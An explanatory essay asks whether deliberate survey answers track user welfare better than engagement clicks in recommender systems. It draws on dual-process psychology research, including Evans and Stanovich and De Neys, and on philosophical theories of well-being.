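# Dual-process reasoning and user welfare: do deliberate choices reflect what is good for people better than affective reactions do?

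## Why would a considered answer say more about welfare than a click?

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos, films or products a person sees, and in what order. Most large ones learn from what people click on, how long they watch, and what they like or reply to. Some economists, psychologists and computer scientists argue that this behaviour is a poor guide to what is good for a person, because much of it is impulsive. They argue that slower, considered answers, which platforms usually collect by survey, are a better guide. They draw on dual-process psychology, a family of theories in which people make judgements and choices in two ways, one automatic and one deliberate.

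Suppose a user opens a video app at eleven at night, meaning to stay five minutes, and watches forty short videos. At midnight she says it was a waste of an hour. The app recorded the forty views but not her remark, so the next evening it offers her similar videos.

Sessions like hers happen, but they are far from typical. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 Android users, mostly undergraduates, for a week and asked them to rate their regret from 1 to 7 after social media sessions. Over 1,445 sessions, the mean rating was 3.46, and the median session lasted only 1.4 minutes, far short of her lost hour. The gap between the time people had meant to spend and the time they felt they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as duration did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). With both in one model, the coefficient for duration fell to 0.18. However,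 participants reported their intention after the session, in the same short questionnaire as their regret, and someone already annoyed with herself may remember a stricter plan than she had. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Xu and Fu, 2024), a week-long study of 17 users, also suggests that intention matters, since participants were most likely to regret viewing comments and content that an algorithm had recommended.

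### How behaviour becomes a preference

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, written with Jens Ludwig and Manish Raghavan, describe the core that most feeds share. The company collects records of the posts a user has liked or interacted with. It trains a model on those records to predict which new posts she will interact with, and it ranks the available posts by that prediction. Where a company cares about several kinds of interaction, it can combine them in a weighted sum:

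score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ might be the predicted probability that she likes the post, p₂ the probability that she comments on it, and so on. The company sets the weights w.

Measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, watch time and session length is called *engagement*. The sum contains only predictions about engagement. Treating a high score as a sign that the user wants the post assumes that what she does shows what she prefers. A preference inferred in this way is called a *revealed preference*. Besbes and Kanoria (2024) write in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* that engagement signals are often only a crude proxy for the user's utility, and that platforms rarely have data on utility itself.

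The alternative to tracking clicks is to ask people what they prefer. A *stated preference* is whatever a person reports when asked, whether or not she thought about it. A *considered preference* is what she would endorse after thinking it over with the relevant information. A hurried rating on a five-star scale is a stated preference but probably not a considered one.

*Automatic processing*, which psychologists also call Type 1 or "System 1", happens without effort or intention and uses little working memory, the limited capacity to hold and manipulate information while thinking. *Controlled processing* (Type 2 or "System 2") takes effort, relies on working memory and can override a first response. An *affective reaction* is an immediate feeling towards something, such as liking, anger, interest or craving. Automatic processing and affective reactions often occur together, but a habit can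 continue with hardly any feeling, as when someone keeps scrolling through posts after losing interest in them.

### The argument in four steps

With these terms the case for asking users comes out as follows.

- **A.** People have two kinds of processing, automatic and controlled.
- **B.** The controlled kind tracks a person's welfare (how well her life goes for her) better than the automatic kind does.
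- **C.** Engagement records mainly the automatic kind.
- **D.** Surveys record the controlled kind.

Ranking should therefore give weight to surveys. In the formula above, that means adding a term, with a positive weight, for the answer the user would probably give if asked about the post. The argument doesn't establish how large the weight should be. It also depends on the premise that the company aims, or ought to aim, at its users' welfare. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that engagement data pose no problem for a company that only wants engagement.

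Each step can fail even if the others hold. Psychologists dispute whether there are two kinds of thinking, so A may be wrong or badly put. Deliberation may lead people to worse choices than their first response would have, which would undermine B. Some engagement is deliberate, which counts against C, and people can fill in a survey as mindlessly as they scroll, which counts against D.

The conclusion could still be true even if one of the steps fails. Ahmed and colleagues reject the idea that self-control is a contest between two systems, preferring an account in which a person weighs reward, effort and forgone alternatives in a single momentary valuation, yet they still find plenty of regret. Survey answers might deserve weight because they carry information that the logs lack, whatever kind of thinking produced them. This claim is more modest than the four-step argument and perhaps easier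 to defend.

### The inversion problem

Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the fullest statement of the critics' case. A designer wants to learn a user's mental state but has data only on behaviour, and must infer the state from that. They call this an *inversion problem* and compare it to sonar. A submarine crew receives echo times and can convert them into distances only by using the speed of sound at a given temperature, pressure and salinity. On this view, interpreting clicks likewise requires a theory of how wanting something leads to clicking on it, even though clicks seem to need no conversion. More clicks will improve the forecast of the next click, but they will never supply that theory.

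Their running example is a "smart" pantry that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. It reliably restocks milk. But the owner can't leave an open bag of Doritos alone, so he has been buying small bags to limit how much he eats. The pantry tracks his consumption and orders larger ones. It predicts his eating accurately, but he ends up eating more Doritos than he wants to.

Their evidence from a real platform is an audit of Facebook that Ludwig and Mullainathan carried out with Agan and Davenport. Facebook's Feed, which learns from quick reactions to posts, ranked posts by friends of another race lower for American users, and posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India. Yet users seemed to value both groups' posts equally when the researchers asked them directly. The same pattern did not appear in the tool that suggests new friends, which learns from choices people make more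 carefully. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The audit therefore gives C some real support for this one bias. Users may have hidden a bias in the survey, since few people will tell a researcher that they care less about their Black friends' posts, but that would not explain the difference between the two Facebook tools or the effect of time pressure. The audit does not show how much of ordinary engagement is automatic.

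Step B has a different basis. In a note, Kleinberg and Mullainathan define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure "true" preferences. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a user who overconsumes content as a party guest overeats potato chips. They treat the preferences of the patient, forward-looking self as the person's "actual" ones, and say that they use the labels "system 1" and "system 2" without relying on the psychology behind them. These are reasonable choices for a model, but they make deliberate choice the standard by stipulation. Theories of welfare differ on whether people's lives go better when they get what they would deliberately choose.

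Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe automatic responses as usually adaptive, and sometimes substantially better than deliberate ones where the environment is predictable and people have had practice. A feed looks like a mixed case by that test, because a user gets thousands of chances to learn which posts amuse her but almost no feedback linking a particular swipe to how she feels the next morning.

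One proposal is to survey a small sample of users in ways meant to reach their "more deliberate selves", learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and extend the result to similar users and posts. The survey is used to calibrate the behavioural data, which still make up most of what the system learns from.

### Wants and shoulds

Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, from the same research circle, made the argument to a wider scientific audience in a short comment, *Human bias in algorithm design*. They contrast revealed preferences with *normative preferences*, a term that Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) use in *How Are Preferences Revealed?* for the preferences that represent a person's actual interests. Morewedge and colleagues list several ways the two can differ, two of which matter here.

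One reason a click can be a poor guide to welfare is fast thinking. Users often lack the time, knowledge or motivation to decide carefully, so they fall back on habit, association and defaults. The other reason is a conflict between "wants" and "shoulds", or between what is most rewarding now and what is most rewarding in the long run. An algorithm observes how the user settles this conflict at the moment of choice, but not what she would have said that morning or will say the next day. On Netflix, for example, people tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow ones that the algorithm recommends.

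A choice can be short-sighted without being automatic, though the four-step argument tends to conflate the two. A person may know she should be asleep, think about it for a moment, and press play anyway. Step C does not describe her choice, because it was not automatic.

Beshears and colleagues had earlier identified five conditions that make a gap between revealed and normative preferences more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. A feed that automatically plays the next video late at night meets at least the first and last conditions. Asking people is only one of the six approaches they recommend for identifying normative preferences. Another is to look at "active decisions", where people have to choose for themselves instead of accepting a default.

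Regulators have started to use similar language. The European Commission claims in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that a constant supply of rewarding new content shifts users' brains into "autopilot mode" and may reduce their self-control. These findings are preliminary, and TikTok strongly rejects them, according to *EU says TikTok's 'addictive design' harms children* (Tamsut, 2026). The Commission's proposed remedies include screen-time breaks and disabling infinite scroll over time. Neither requires a survey, so someone could accept A to C, doubt D, and still side with the Commission.

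### The presumption in favour of behaviour

Mark Zuckerberg defended the opposite view before a Los Angeles jury in February 2026, in a case brought by a young woman who blamed social media companies for her addiction. *Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that he held to the "basic assumption" that people will use something more if it is valuable to them. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation (Axios, *Meta and YouTube found negligent in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026), and Meta and Google promised to appeal (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). A verdict about one plaintiff does not show how often use and value diverge for everyone else, and the assumption should be considered more fairly than a hostile cross-examination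 allows.

People usually know what they are doing. The user with the forty videos knows how tired she is and what else she could do with the hour. She gives up time to watch, whereas she gives up little by answering a survey and may answer in a way that flatters her. Morewedge and colleagues allow that someone may value learning about the economy and still feel that sports news is all she can handle after work. A designer who gives a user's choices less weight replaces them with his own theory of her mind, which is paternalistic even when he means well.

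Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, add a philosophical objection. They discuss a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most would have been hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than workers who chose just after lunch. The time of day when someone fills in a form is no good reason to prefer a Mars bar next week, so the pattern looks irrational, but it does not show which choice was the mistake. Infante and colleagues argue that calling the healthy snack the true preference requires imagining a rational agent trapped inside the psychological one, and that nobody has explained this inner agent's psychology. They also suspect that the phrase "as judged by themselves", which advocates of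 nudging attach to their aims, makes the paternalism easier to accept. They do accept that some choices are clear mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing, but watching forty videos is not much like that.

A fair reply to this objection is that the user herself, not an outside expert, called the hour a waste. Ranking by watch time alone isn't neutral either, because it gives priority to what she chose at eleven o'clock over what she concluded at midnight. The objection still establishes that anyone who prefers one of her judgments to the other has to justify that preference, and that the conflict between them isn't enough to justify it.

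### Fast and slow, feeling and reasoning, done and said

Much of the argument's appeal comes from treating three contrasts as one: fast versus slow responses, feeling versus reasoning, and what people do versus what they say. If the three always coincided, a click would be quick, emotional and mindless, while a survey answer would be slow, reasoned and wise, and steps C and D would need little evidence.

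In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend a dual-process theory that defines the two types of processing by whether they require working memory and whether they run autonomously. They treat speed as only a typical correlate, and they count as fallacies the popular beliefs that fast processing must be Type 1 and that Type 1 is always the source of bias. Emotion is even more loosely connected to the scheme. In an earlier review, Evans (2008) left it out of his table of attributes, though he remarked that it would clearly belong on the System 1 side.

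A few ordinary acts on a platform show how the contrasts cross.

| Act | Speed | Feeling or reasoning | Done or said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting the next video play | Fast | Often little of either | Done |
| Spending ten minutes on a furious reply | Slow | Both | Done |
| Saving a documentary to a watch list | Often slower | Mostly reasoning | Done |
| Tapping a smiling face in a pop-up survey | Fast | Mostly feeling | Said |
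| Calling last night's hour a waste | Slow | Both | Said |

The last row matters most for the opening case. Ahmed and colleagues treat regret as partly cognitive and partly affective. A person compares what she did with what she might have done, and feels bad about the difference. So the answer that critics of engagement want platforms to heed is partly a feeling. Morewedge and colleagues offer the Netflix watch list as an expression of people's "shoulds", but adding a title to the list is also a behavior, recorded in the same logs as viewing.

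A platform could give more weight to its users' more deliberate behaviour without asking them anything, an option that the four-step argument leaves out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan observe that clicking may be more automatic than finishing an article or commenting on it. They think that relying more on the deliberate behaviour would help but not fully solve the problem, because a measure less prone to bias can still be biased. Effort may also be a poor guide to welfare. The furious reply takes time and effort, but its author may well wish the next day that the app had never shown her the post.

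## Are there really two kinds of thinking?

Almost no psychologists doubt that people answer some questions immediately and have to work others out. Psychologists disagree about whether these experiences come from two kinds of process or from one process that varies in effort, and step A depends on the answer. They also disagree about which other contrasts, such as biased versus correct or unconscious versus conscious, accompany this difference.

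### From visual search to System 1 and System 2

The terms "automatic" and "controlled" owe much to a pair of papers that Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin published in 1977. Their participants memorised a few characters and then looked for them in displays that flashed past. In one condition, a target never appeared as a distractor. After long practice, participants spotted such targets almost as fast in a crowded display as in a sparse one. In the other condition, a target on one trial might be a distractor on the next. Every extra character to remember or inspect then slowed participants down, however much they practised. Schneider and Shiffrin called the effortless spotting automatic detection and the laborious checking controlled search. Automatic processing in this sense is a skill learned through consistent practice, and it need not involve error or feeling.

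Researchers studying reasoning separately arrived at a similar distinction. In Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must pick the cards they would need to turn over to test the rule that any card with an A has a 3 on its back. The answer is A and 7, since only an A without a 3 would break the rule, but only about 10 percent of people get it right. Most pick A alone or A and 3, the cards that the rule mentions. Wason and Jonathan Evans found in 1975 that people who had picked cards by matching them to the rule in this way still explained their choice by the logic of the task. When the rule said that an A does *not* have a 3 on its back, matching happened to produce the right cards, and people then gave sound reasons for them. Wason and Evans suggested that one process had picked the cards and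 another had composed the reasons afterwards. If they were right, people sometimes think hard only to defend an answer they already have.

Keith Stanovich grouped a dozen or so dual-process theories under the neutral labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999, and by 2004 his list had grown to 23. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick used the labels in 2002 for a theory of judgement. On their account, System 1 quickly produces an answer, often to an easier question than the one asked, and System 2 may accept, correct or replace it. Theorists also kept adding contrasts between the two systems. By 2013, when Evans and Stanovich published a joint paper, these included fast and slow, parallel and serial, associative and rule-based, biased and correct, and evolutionarily old and new.

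Evans and Stanovich cut this list down to autonomy and the use of working memory. Both had already stopped using the label "System 1" because it suggests a single system, but they see a mix of conditioned responses, overlearned habits, innate modules and some processes that regulate emotion. These have only one thing in common, which is that they run when their trigger appears. Evans and Stanovich also add to the definition of Type 2 processing what Stanovich calls *cognitive decoupling*, the ability to keep a supposition separate from what one believes. A person lying in bed with her phone is decoupling when she imagines how she would feel tomorrow if she put it down now.

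Their defence became the second-most cited of the papers that Sage's journals published in 2013, according to Social Science Space's *Paper to Advance Debate on Dual-Process Theories Genuinely Advanced Debate* (2024).

### Overriding a first answer

Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, from 2005, consists of three short questions with tempting wrong answers. One asks for the price of a ball, given that a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind almost immediately, because $1.10 splits so neatly into a dollar and ten cents. But if the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Writing b for the price of the ball,

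b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2b = 0.10 and b = 0.05.

Evans and Stanovich hold a *default-interventionist* theory, on which the first answer stands unless reflection intervenes. To get from ten cents to five, a person has to doubt her first answer, hold it back, and work out a better one. She can fail at any of these steps. She may feel no doubt, and Evans and Stanovich report that people who are confident in a first answer are less likely to rethink it, even on tasks where confidence has no relation to accuracy. Or she may doubt her answer but be unable to do the algebra. So a poor score on the test doesn't by itself show that someone is impulsive.

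The other classic demonstration is *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In 1983, Evans, Barston and Pollard reported experiments that asked people whether conclusions followed necessarily from their premises. One argument started from the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and concluded that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is believable but doesn't follow from the premises. Across three experiments, 71 percent of participants accepted the argument.

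The argument is invalid. In a world where expensive cigarettes are addictive, cheap ones are not, and nothing else is, both premises are true but the conclusion is false, because everything addictive is a cigarette. To see this, a person has to set aside her knowledge that many other things are addictive. Only 10 percent of people accepted an argument of the same form that concluded that some millionaires are not rich people.

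| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% accepted | 56% accepted |
| Invalid argument | 71% accepted | 10% accepted |

Both logic and belief clearly affected the answers. But the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out that two influences don't have to come from two kinds of processing, since a single process might weigh both. Evans and Stanovich accept that conflict between logic and belief proves little by itself, and rely instead on experiments that interfere with reflection. When people have to answer quickly, or while keeping something else in working memory, their logical accuracy falls and their belief bias grows. If these demands only made the task harder, we would expect people to guess more, which would weaken the influence of belief as well as logic.

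Participants with higher cognitive ability resist belief bias better, but only when the experimenter specifically tells them to reason logically. Evidently, people who can override an answer don't always do so.

Evans and Stanovich also cite brain imaging, including one study that is closer to the situation of the user with her phone than any puzzle about cigarettes. McClure and colleagues (2004) reported that choices of immediate money were associated with activity in the limbic system, and choices involving deferred money with activity in frontal regions. The finding fits the theory, since weighing a later reward requires imagining the future, but we can't infer from it which choices were better for the people who made them.

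### Features that do not travel together

Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that two-system theories rest on vague concepts, questionable methods and too little evidence. Much of their criticism concerns the long tables of paired features that theorists used to argue that the systems differ in kind. Keren and Schul doubted that the features listed for each system reliably occur together, and if they don't, it is unclear why there should be two systems instead of five, or one. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer raised the same worry, noting that six two-way contrasts allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but under a strict two-system theory only two of them ever occur.

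David Melnikoff and John Bargh challenged the two-type distinction in a 2018 article, *The Mythical Number Two*. In the popular version, one type of process is unintentional, unconscious, uncontrollable and efficient, and the other is intentional, conscious, controllable and inefficient. Melnikoff and Bargh argued that the evidence doesn't support this grouping and that well-established findings contradict it. A practised typist, for example, means to write the sentence and can stop whenever she likes, but she finds the keys with almost no effort and could hardly say where her fingers went.

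Behaviour on a phone is just as mixed. Someone may open an app without having decided to, notice at once that she has done so, and be able to close it again. Her act was unintentional but conscious and controllable. If a critic of engagement calls it "automatic", we need to know in which sense, because an unintended act is weak evidence of what she wants, while an act she noticed and could have stopped, but didn't, is perhaps somewhat better evidence.

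Evans and Stanovich had answered this line of criticism before Melnikoff and Bargh wrote. They call it a straw man to demand that the features of each type always occur together, and say that a theory of two types needs only one property that all Type 2 processes have and all Type 1 processes lack. They propose reliance on working memory as that property. They add that people can do Type 2 thinking more or less carefully, so continuous variation in effort within it does not refute a difference in kind.

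This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it makes the theory harder to use against engagement data. Under the old list, showing that a click came from System 1 also showed that it was unconscious, impulsive and probably mistaken. Under the new definition, it shows only that the click made little demand on working memory, and each of the other properties would need separate evidence. Some critics doubt that even the narrower definition picks out two different kinds of thinking. *Only One?* (2013), a reply published in the same issue, argues that Evans and Stanovich first criticise the old distinctions and then bring them back, and that their model ends up looking much like the single-process account they oppose.

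### When the first answer is already right

De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, disputes an assumption that Evans and Stanovich keep. They expect intuition to produce the tempting answer in problems like the bat and the ball, and deliberation to produce the correct one. De Neys uses the term *exclusivity* for this assumption that people can reach the correct answer only by deliberating.

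Bence Bago and De Neys tested the assumption with a *two-response* design, which Thompson, Turner and Pennycook introduced in 2011. Participants see a problem and must give the first answer that comes to mind. To keep them from deliberating, the experimenters impose a short deadline and make them hold something else in memory, such as a pattern of dots. Participants then see the same problem again and answer it with no deadline and nothing to memorise.

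If people get the bat-and-ball problem right by overriding an intuition, those who finish with five cents should have started with ten. The relevant figure is therefore the share of correct final answers that were correct from the start:

share = (right, then right) / [(right, then right) + (wrong, then right)]

Under strict exclusivity, the share of people right after deliberating who had also been right under pressure should be near zero. De Neys reports that these people had often been right under pressure, and that this was the typical result for the bat-and-ball problem and other classic problems. Some people did correct a wrong first answer, but this was less common. The result means that those who reason well frequently have good intuitions to begin with. It doesn't mean that most people's first answers are correct, because the share leaves out everyone who finished with the wrong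 answer.

Larger experiments of the older kind support this. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) gave people a wide range of bias problems and found that restricting deliberation lowered accuracy from 62 to 52 percent. That is a real loss, but about five-sixths of the original accuracy remained. Lucky guesses may account for some of what remained.

Even people who give the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem seem to sense that it might be wrong. They tend to take longer and feel less confident than they do on a matched problem without the trap, including when a deadline or a memory load limits reflection. A few studies have failed to find this effect.

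Defenders of exclusivity can reply that participants may have deliberated briefly before the deadline. De Neys concedes that no experiment can rule this out, because the theory does not specify how many seconds or how much working memory deliberation takes. But he notes that tighter deadlines and heavier memory loads generally did not change the results, and that the evidence *for* exclusivity came from the same methods.

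People who answered correctly at the first stage often struggled to explain why, whereas those who answered correctly after deliberating could usually justify their answer. Some researchers also suspect that "logical" intuitions respond to surface features that merely tend to accompany valid arguments.

### What makes people stop and think

De Neys also has a conceptual objection to exclusivity. On the usual account, people start to deliberate when their intuition conflicts with the answer they would reach by deliberating. But they can't detect that conflict until they have deliberated. Adding a third system to monitor the other two doesn't help, because it would also need the deliberate answer first. Running both kinds of thinking all the time would solve the problem, but it would waste the effort that intuition is supposed to save.

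His solution is to let the conflict arise between intuitions. Suppose that drawing a red marble wins a prize, and that a person may draw from a small tray with 1 red marble among 10 or from a large tray with 9 among 100. The number of red marbles prompts the intuition "large tray". The proportions, 10 percent against 9, prompt the intuition "small tray" in anyone who has practised fractions enough. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, and the person's uncertainty is

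U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

where I₁ and I₂ are the two strengths. She begins to deliberate when U rises above a threshold, d, and stops when it falls below d again.

Suppose, for example, that d is 0.7. If "large" has a strength of 0.8 and "small" has a strength of 0.3, U is 0.5, and she takes the large tray without deliberating. If "small" has a strength of 0.7 instead, U is 0.9, and she deliberates. If comparing the proportions then weakens "large" to 0.2, U drops to 0.5, and she stops deliberating and takes the small tray. A statistician might start with "small" at 0.9 and "large" at 0.3, which makes U 0.4, and choose correctly without deliberating.

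De Neys regards the formula as a first sketch. It gives a U of 1 both for two weak intuitions of 0.1 and for two strong ones of 0.9. He suggests multiplying by both strengths, which would give 0.01 for the weak pair and 0.81 for the strong pair. Taken literally, though, the multiplication also gives zero when no intuition comes to mind, which is when people most need to think and when the original formula gives its maximum. The model also assumes that correct intuitions come from practice, much as Schneider and Shiffrin's targets came to stand out, but De Neys acknowledges that there is little direct evidence for this so far.

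The model complicates the argument about feeds because whether a person deliberates depends on how evenly matched her intuitions are, and one intuition can dominate even when the choice matters a great deal to her welfare. The user with the forty videos may have felt a strong pull towards the next video and only a faint thought of sleep, in which case she would not have deliberated, however much the sleep mattered. Deliberation might not have helped her either, since De Neys, like Wason and Evans, allows that people use it to justify what they were already inclined to do.

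The journal printed De Neys's article with more than thirty commentaries. Frankish (2023), in *Toward dual-process theory 3.0*, goes further than De Neys and proposes that System 1 generates and sustains deliberate thinking as well as starting it. Another commentary, *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023), accepts the model but suggests separating fast and slow processes less sharply. De Neys leaves open whether the two kinds of process differ in kind or in degree, and says his criticisms apply either way.

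Feiman (2023) argues in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence* that De Neys still makes the deeper mistake. Experiments that set one process against another show how much the first interferes with the second, but reveal little about how the second works on its own. The same caution seems to apply to preferences. When someone watches the next video instead of going to sleep, we learn which inclination was stronger under those conditions, but not much about how the person values sleep when nothing is playing.

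Tinghög, Koppel and Västfjäll take a more relaxed view. They agree that the evidence does not support exclusivity, but they think dual-process theory became influential because it is practically impossible to falsify. They compare it to expected utility theory in economics, a framework that researchers can adapt to almost any behaviour and then use to build more specific models. That may be good enough for a research programme, but it is less useful to a company deciding which clicks to discount, because the company cannot use a framework that fits almost any behaviour to identify the clicks that misrepresent what people want.

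### Fast preferences

The argument for asking users requires only that people have more control over some responses than others, not that there are two kinds of thinking. Experiments support this weaker claim well. When researchers reduce control with deadlines and memory loads, or increase it with instructions and incentives, answers shift in predictable directions. But researchers have not found a fixed link between speed and error, or between speed and emotion.

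Nearly all the puzzles above have a correct answer, but most choices on a platform don't. Experiments on generosity are closer to those choices, because they ask people to divide money between themselves and others. Dual-process theorists disagreed about which impulse people have in these experiments. Some held that people are selfish by instinct and need self-control to share, while others held that sharing comes naturally and calculation makes people selfish. Rand's meta-analysis (2019) found that restricting deliberation or favouring intuition raised generous choices by only 3.1 percent on average. In two-response versions, people who chose selfishly after reflection had typically also done so in their first response. Dividing money with strangers is very different from choosing videos, but these results give us reason to doubt that a considered preference is usually the opposite of a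 hasty one.

Research on moral dilemmas suggests that fast thinking isn't always emotional. According to a well-known theory of Joshua Greene's, people's quick emotional response is to reject killing one person to save five, and they need slow reasoning to count the lives. But Bago and De Neys found that people who favoured saving the five after deliberation had usually favoured it at once, so a quick response can apparently reflect the number of lives at stake as well as emotion.

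Whether a fast response is likely to be mistaken depends a good deal on the environment. Predictability and practice help, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan observed, but Evans and Stanovich add that nobody must be exploiting automatic responses. They call an environment *hostile* when others work out what triggers these responses and arrange the triggers for their own advantage, as in advertisements and supermarket layouts. A feed ranked for engagement may also be hostile, since a model trained on clicks can learn which cues trigger a response without any person having to identify them. This gives critics of engagement a better reason for suspicion than speed does, but they would have to show that it applies to particular feeds and kinds of post.

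Control is harder to measure outside the laboratory than to manipulate inside it. Experimenters have applied the same manipulations to consumer choices, and others have tried to measure how automatic people's use of Facebook is. Stupple and Ball give a reason for caution about treating slow responses as considered ones. In another question from Frederick's test, lily pads double in area every day and cover a lake in 48 days, and people must say when the pads covered half of it. The tempting answer is 24 and the correct one is 47. On average, the slowest people were those who resisted the tempting answer but still got the problem wrong. Stupple and Ball recommend combining response times with measures of confidence and individual differences, which a platform lacks if it logs only how long someone paused over a post.

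## What counts as a user's welfare, and who judges it?

Step B compares how well controlled and automatic processing track welfare, so it needs a standard of welfare that comes from neither. If a person's welfare were whatever she concludes on reflection is good for her, B would be true by definition and no experiment could count against it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes well-being as what is ultimately good for a person, rather than good as a means to something else. Money is only a means, whereas pleasure or friendship might be good in itself. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) follows Derek Parfit's 1984 division of theories of well-being into hedonism, desire-satisfaction theories and objective-list theories. These theories can disagree about whether the same evening was good for someone.

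### One evening under each theory

Suppose the user who watched forty videos between eleven and midnight was amused for the first half-hour and felt nothing much during the second. One video reminded her of her sister, and the two swapped messages about it while she watched. The next morning she was tired.

According to hedonism, only pleasure is ultimately good for her and only unpleasant feeling is ultimately bad. Say that each minute of the first half-hour was worth 2 points, each minute of the second was worth 0, and each tired minute the next day was 1 point worse than it would have been after a full night's sleep. If sleep itself scores 0 and she was tired for m minutes, the total is

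(30 × 2) + (30 × 0) − (m × 1) = 60 − m

The hour of watching was good for her if the tiredness lasted less than an hour, and bad if it lasted longer. The app's record of her watch time does not include how long the tiredness lasted, and she could not report that in a survey at midnight either.

On a theory of actual desires, her life goes better when she gets what she wants, whether or not she feels any satisfaction. That evening she satisfied forty small desires, each for the next video, but not her desire for sleep. Strength presumably matters as well as number, so the forty may not outweigh the one. Parfit also distinguished theories that add up all of a person's desires from *global* theories, which count only her desires about large parts of her life or the whole of it. On a global theory, one late night hardly matters, but a year of them might. *Life satisfaction theories*, a working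 paper, argues that people who equate wellbeing with life satisfaction, as many social scientists do, really hold a global desire theory, and that the theory is implausible. If so, a company that asks users how satisfied they are with their lives to measure their welfare is assuming a global desire theory.

Desires can rest on mistakes, so many philosophers count only the desires a person would have if she were better informed. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts at the right moments. If a user pictured tomorrow's tiredness every time she reached for the next video, and stopped wanting it as a result, her desire would fail the test. This procedure weakens a desire more through repeated exposure to the facts than through argument, so even this idealised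 standard doesn't rely on controlled processing alone.

In Peter Railton's 1986 version, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. Railton identifies a person's good with what his fully informed self would want him to want in his actual situation, rather than what the informed self would want for himself. A user who knew everything would have no use for a cookery video, but she might still want her ordinary self to watch one.

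Nobody can consult such an adviser. David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned in the 1990s whether one mind could grasp all the lives open to a person well enough to compare them. More practically, a company that claims to know what its users' informed selves would want may just be reporting its own opinion.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person even if she neither wants nor enjoys them. According to PhilPapers' *Well-Being*, subjective theorists hold that something can be good for a person only if she has a favourable attitude towards it, or would have one under ideal conditions, while objective theorists deny this.

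| Theory | The hour of videos | Her remark at midnight that it was a waste |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Good if she is tired for less than an hour | A memory of her feelings, which may be wrong |
| Actual desires | Good if the videos together mattered more to her than sleep | Evidence that a desire went unmet |
| Informed desires | Probably good until half past eleven and bad afterwards | Better evidence the more she knows and the calmer she is |
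| Objective list | Poor, apart from the messages with her sister | An opinion, which the facts may or may not support |

An informed-desire theory comes close to guaranteeing step B, but only for deliberation with full information, which people answering a pop-up survey are far from having. On a hedonist theory, deliberation is reliable only as far as it predicts or reports feelings correctly. On an objective-list theory, clicks and survey answers could both be poor evidence of welfare, since a person may undervalue a friendship in either.

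### Wanting to want something else

People who complain about their feeds often wish they didn't want to watch what they're shown. Harry Frankfurt gave the standard account of such wishes in a 1971 essay on free will. Wanting to watch the next video is a first-order desire, and wanting not to have that desire is a second-order desire. When a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

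He contrasts two drug addicts who both take the drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving and struggles against it, while the willing addict is glad of his and would try to revive it if it faded. Similarly, two users may leave identical viewing logs although one of them rejects the desire that keeps her watching, which is a good reason to ask people about their desires.

But a person can endorse a desire without benefiting from it. The drug may damage the willing addict's health as badly as the unwilling addict's. A user who is ashamed of loving soap-opera clips might be better off if she kept watching them and stopped feeling ashamed. Frankfurt used the hierarchy to explain what makes a will free and did not offer it as a theory of welfare.

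Another of his examples shows that even "I want to want this" can be misleading. A doctor who treats addicts wishes he could feel their craving, to understand them better. He wants to desire the drug but has no wish to take it. Similarly, a user who says she would like to be someone who wants to watch documentaries may have no wish to watch them, so a feed full of documentaries might not please her.

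Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are just more desires, and asked what gives them special authority over first-order ones. One answer is that they express what a person values. This may well be right, but then their authority comes from her values, and she could be as mistaken about those as about anything else.

### Feelings in the moment and in memory

Daniel Kahneman distinguished *decision utility*, the value implied by a person's choices, from *experienced utility*, the pleasure or pain they feel moment by moment. In a 1997 paper with Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, he set out conditions under which an observer could measure the experienced utility of an episode by adding up the utility of its moments. He also distinguished both from *remembered utility*, which turned out to follow different rules.

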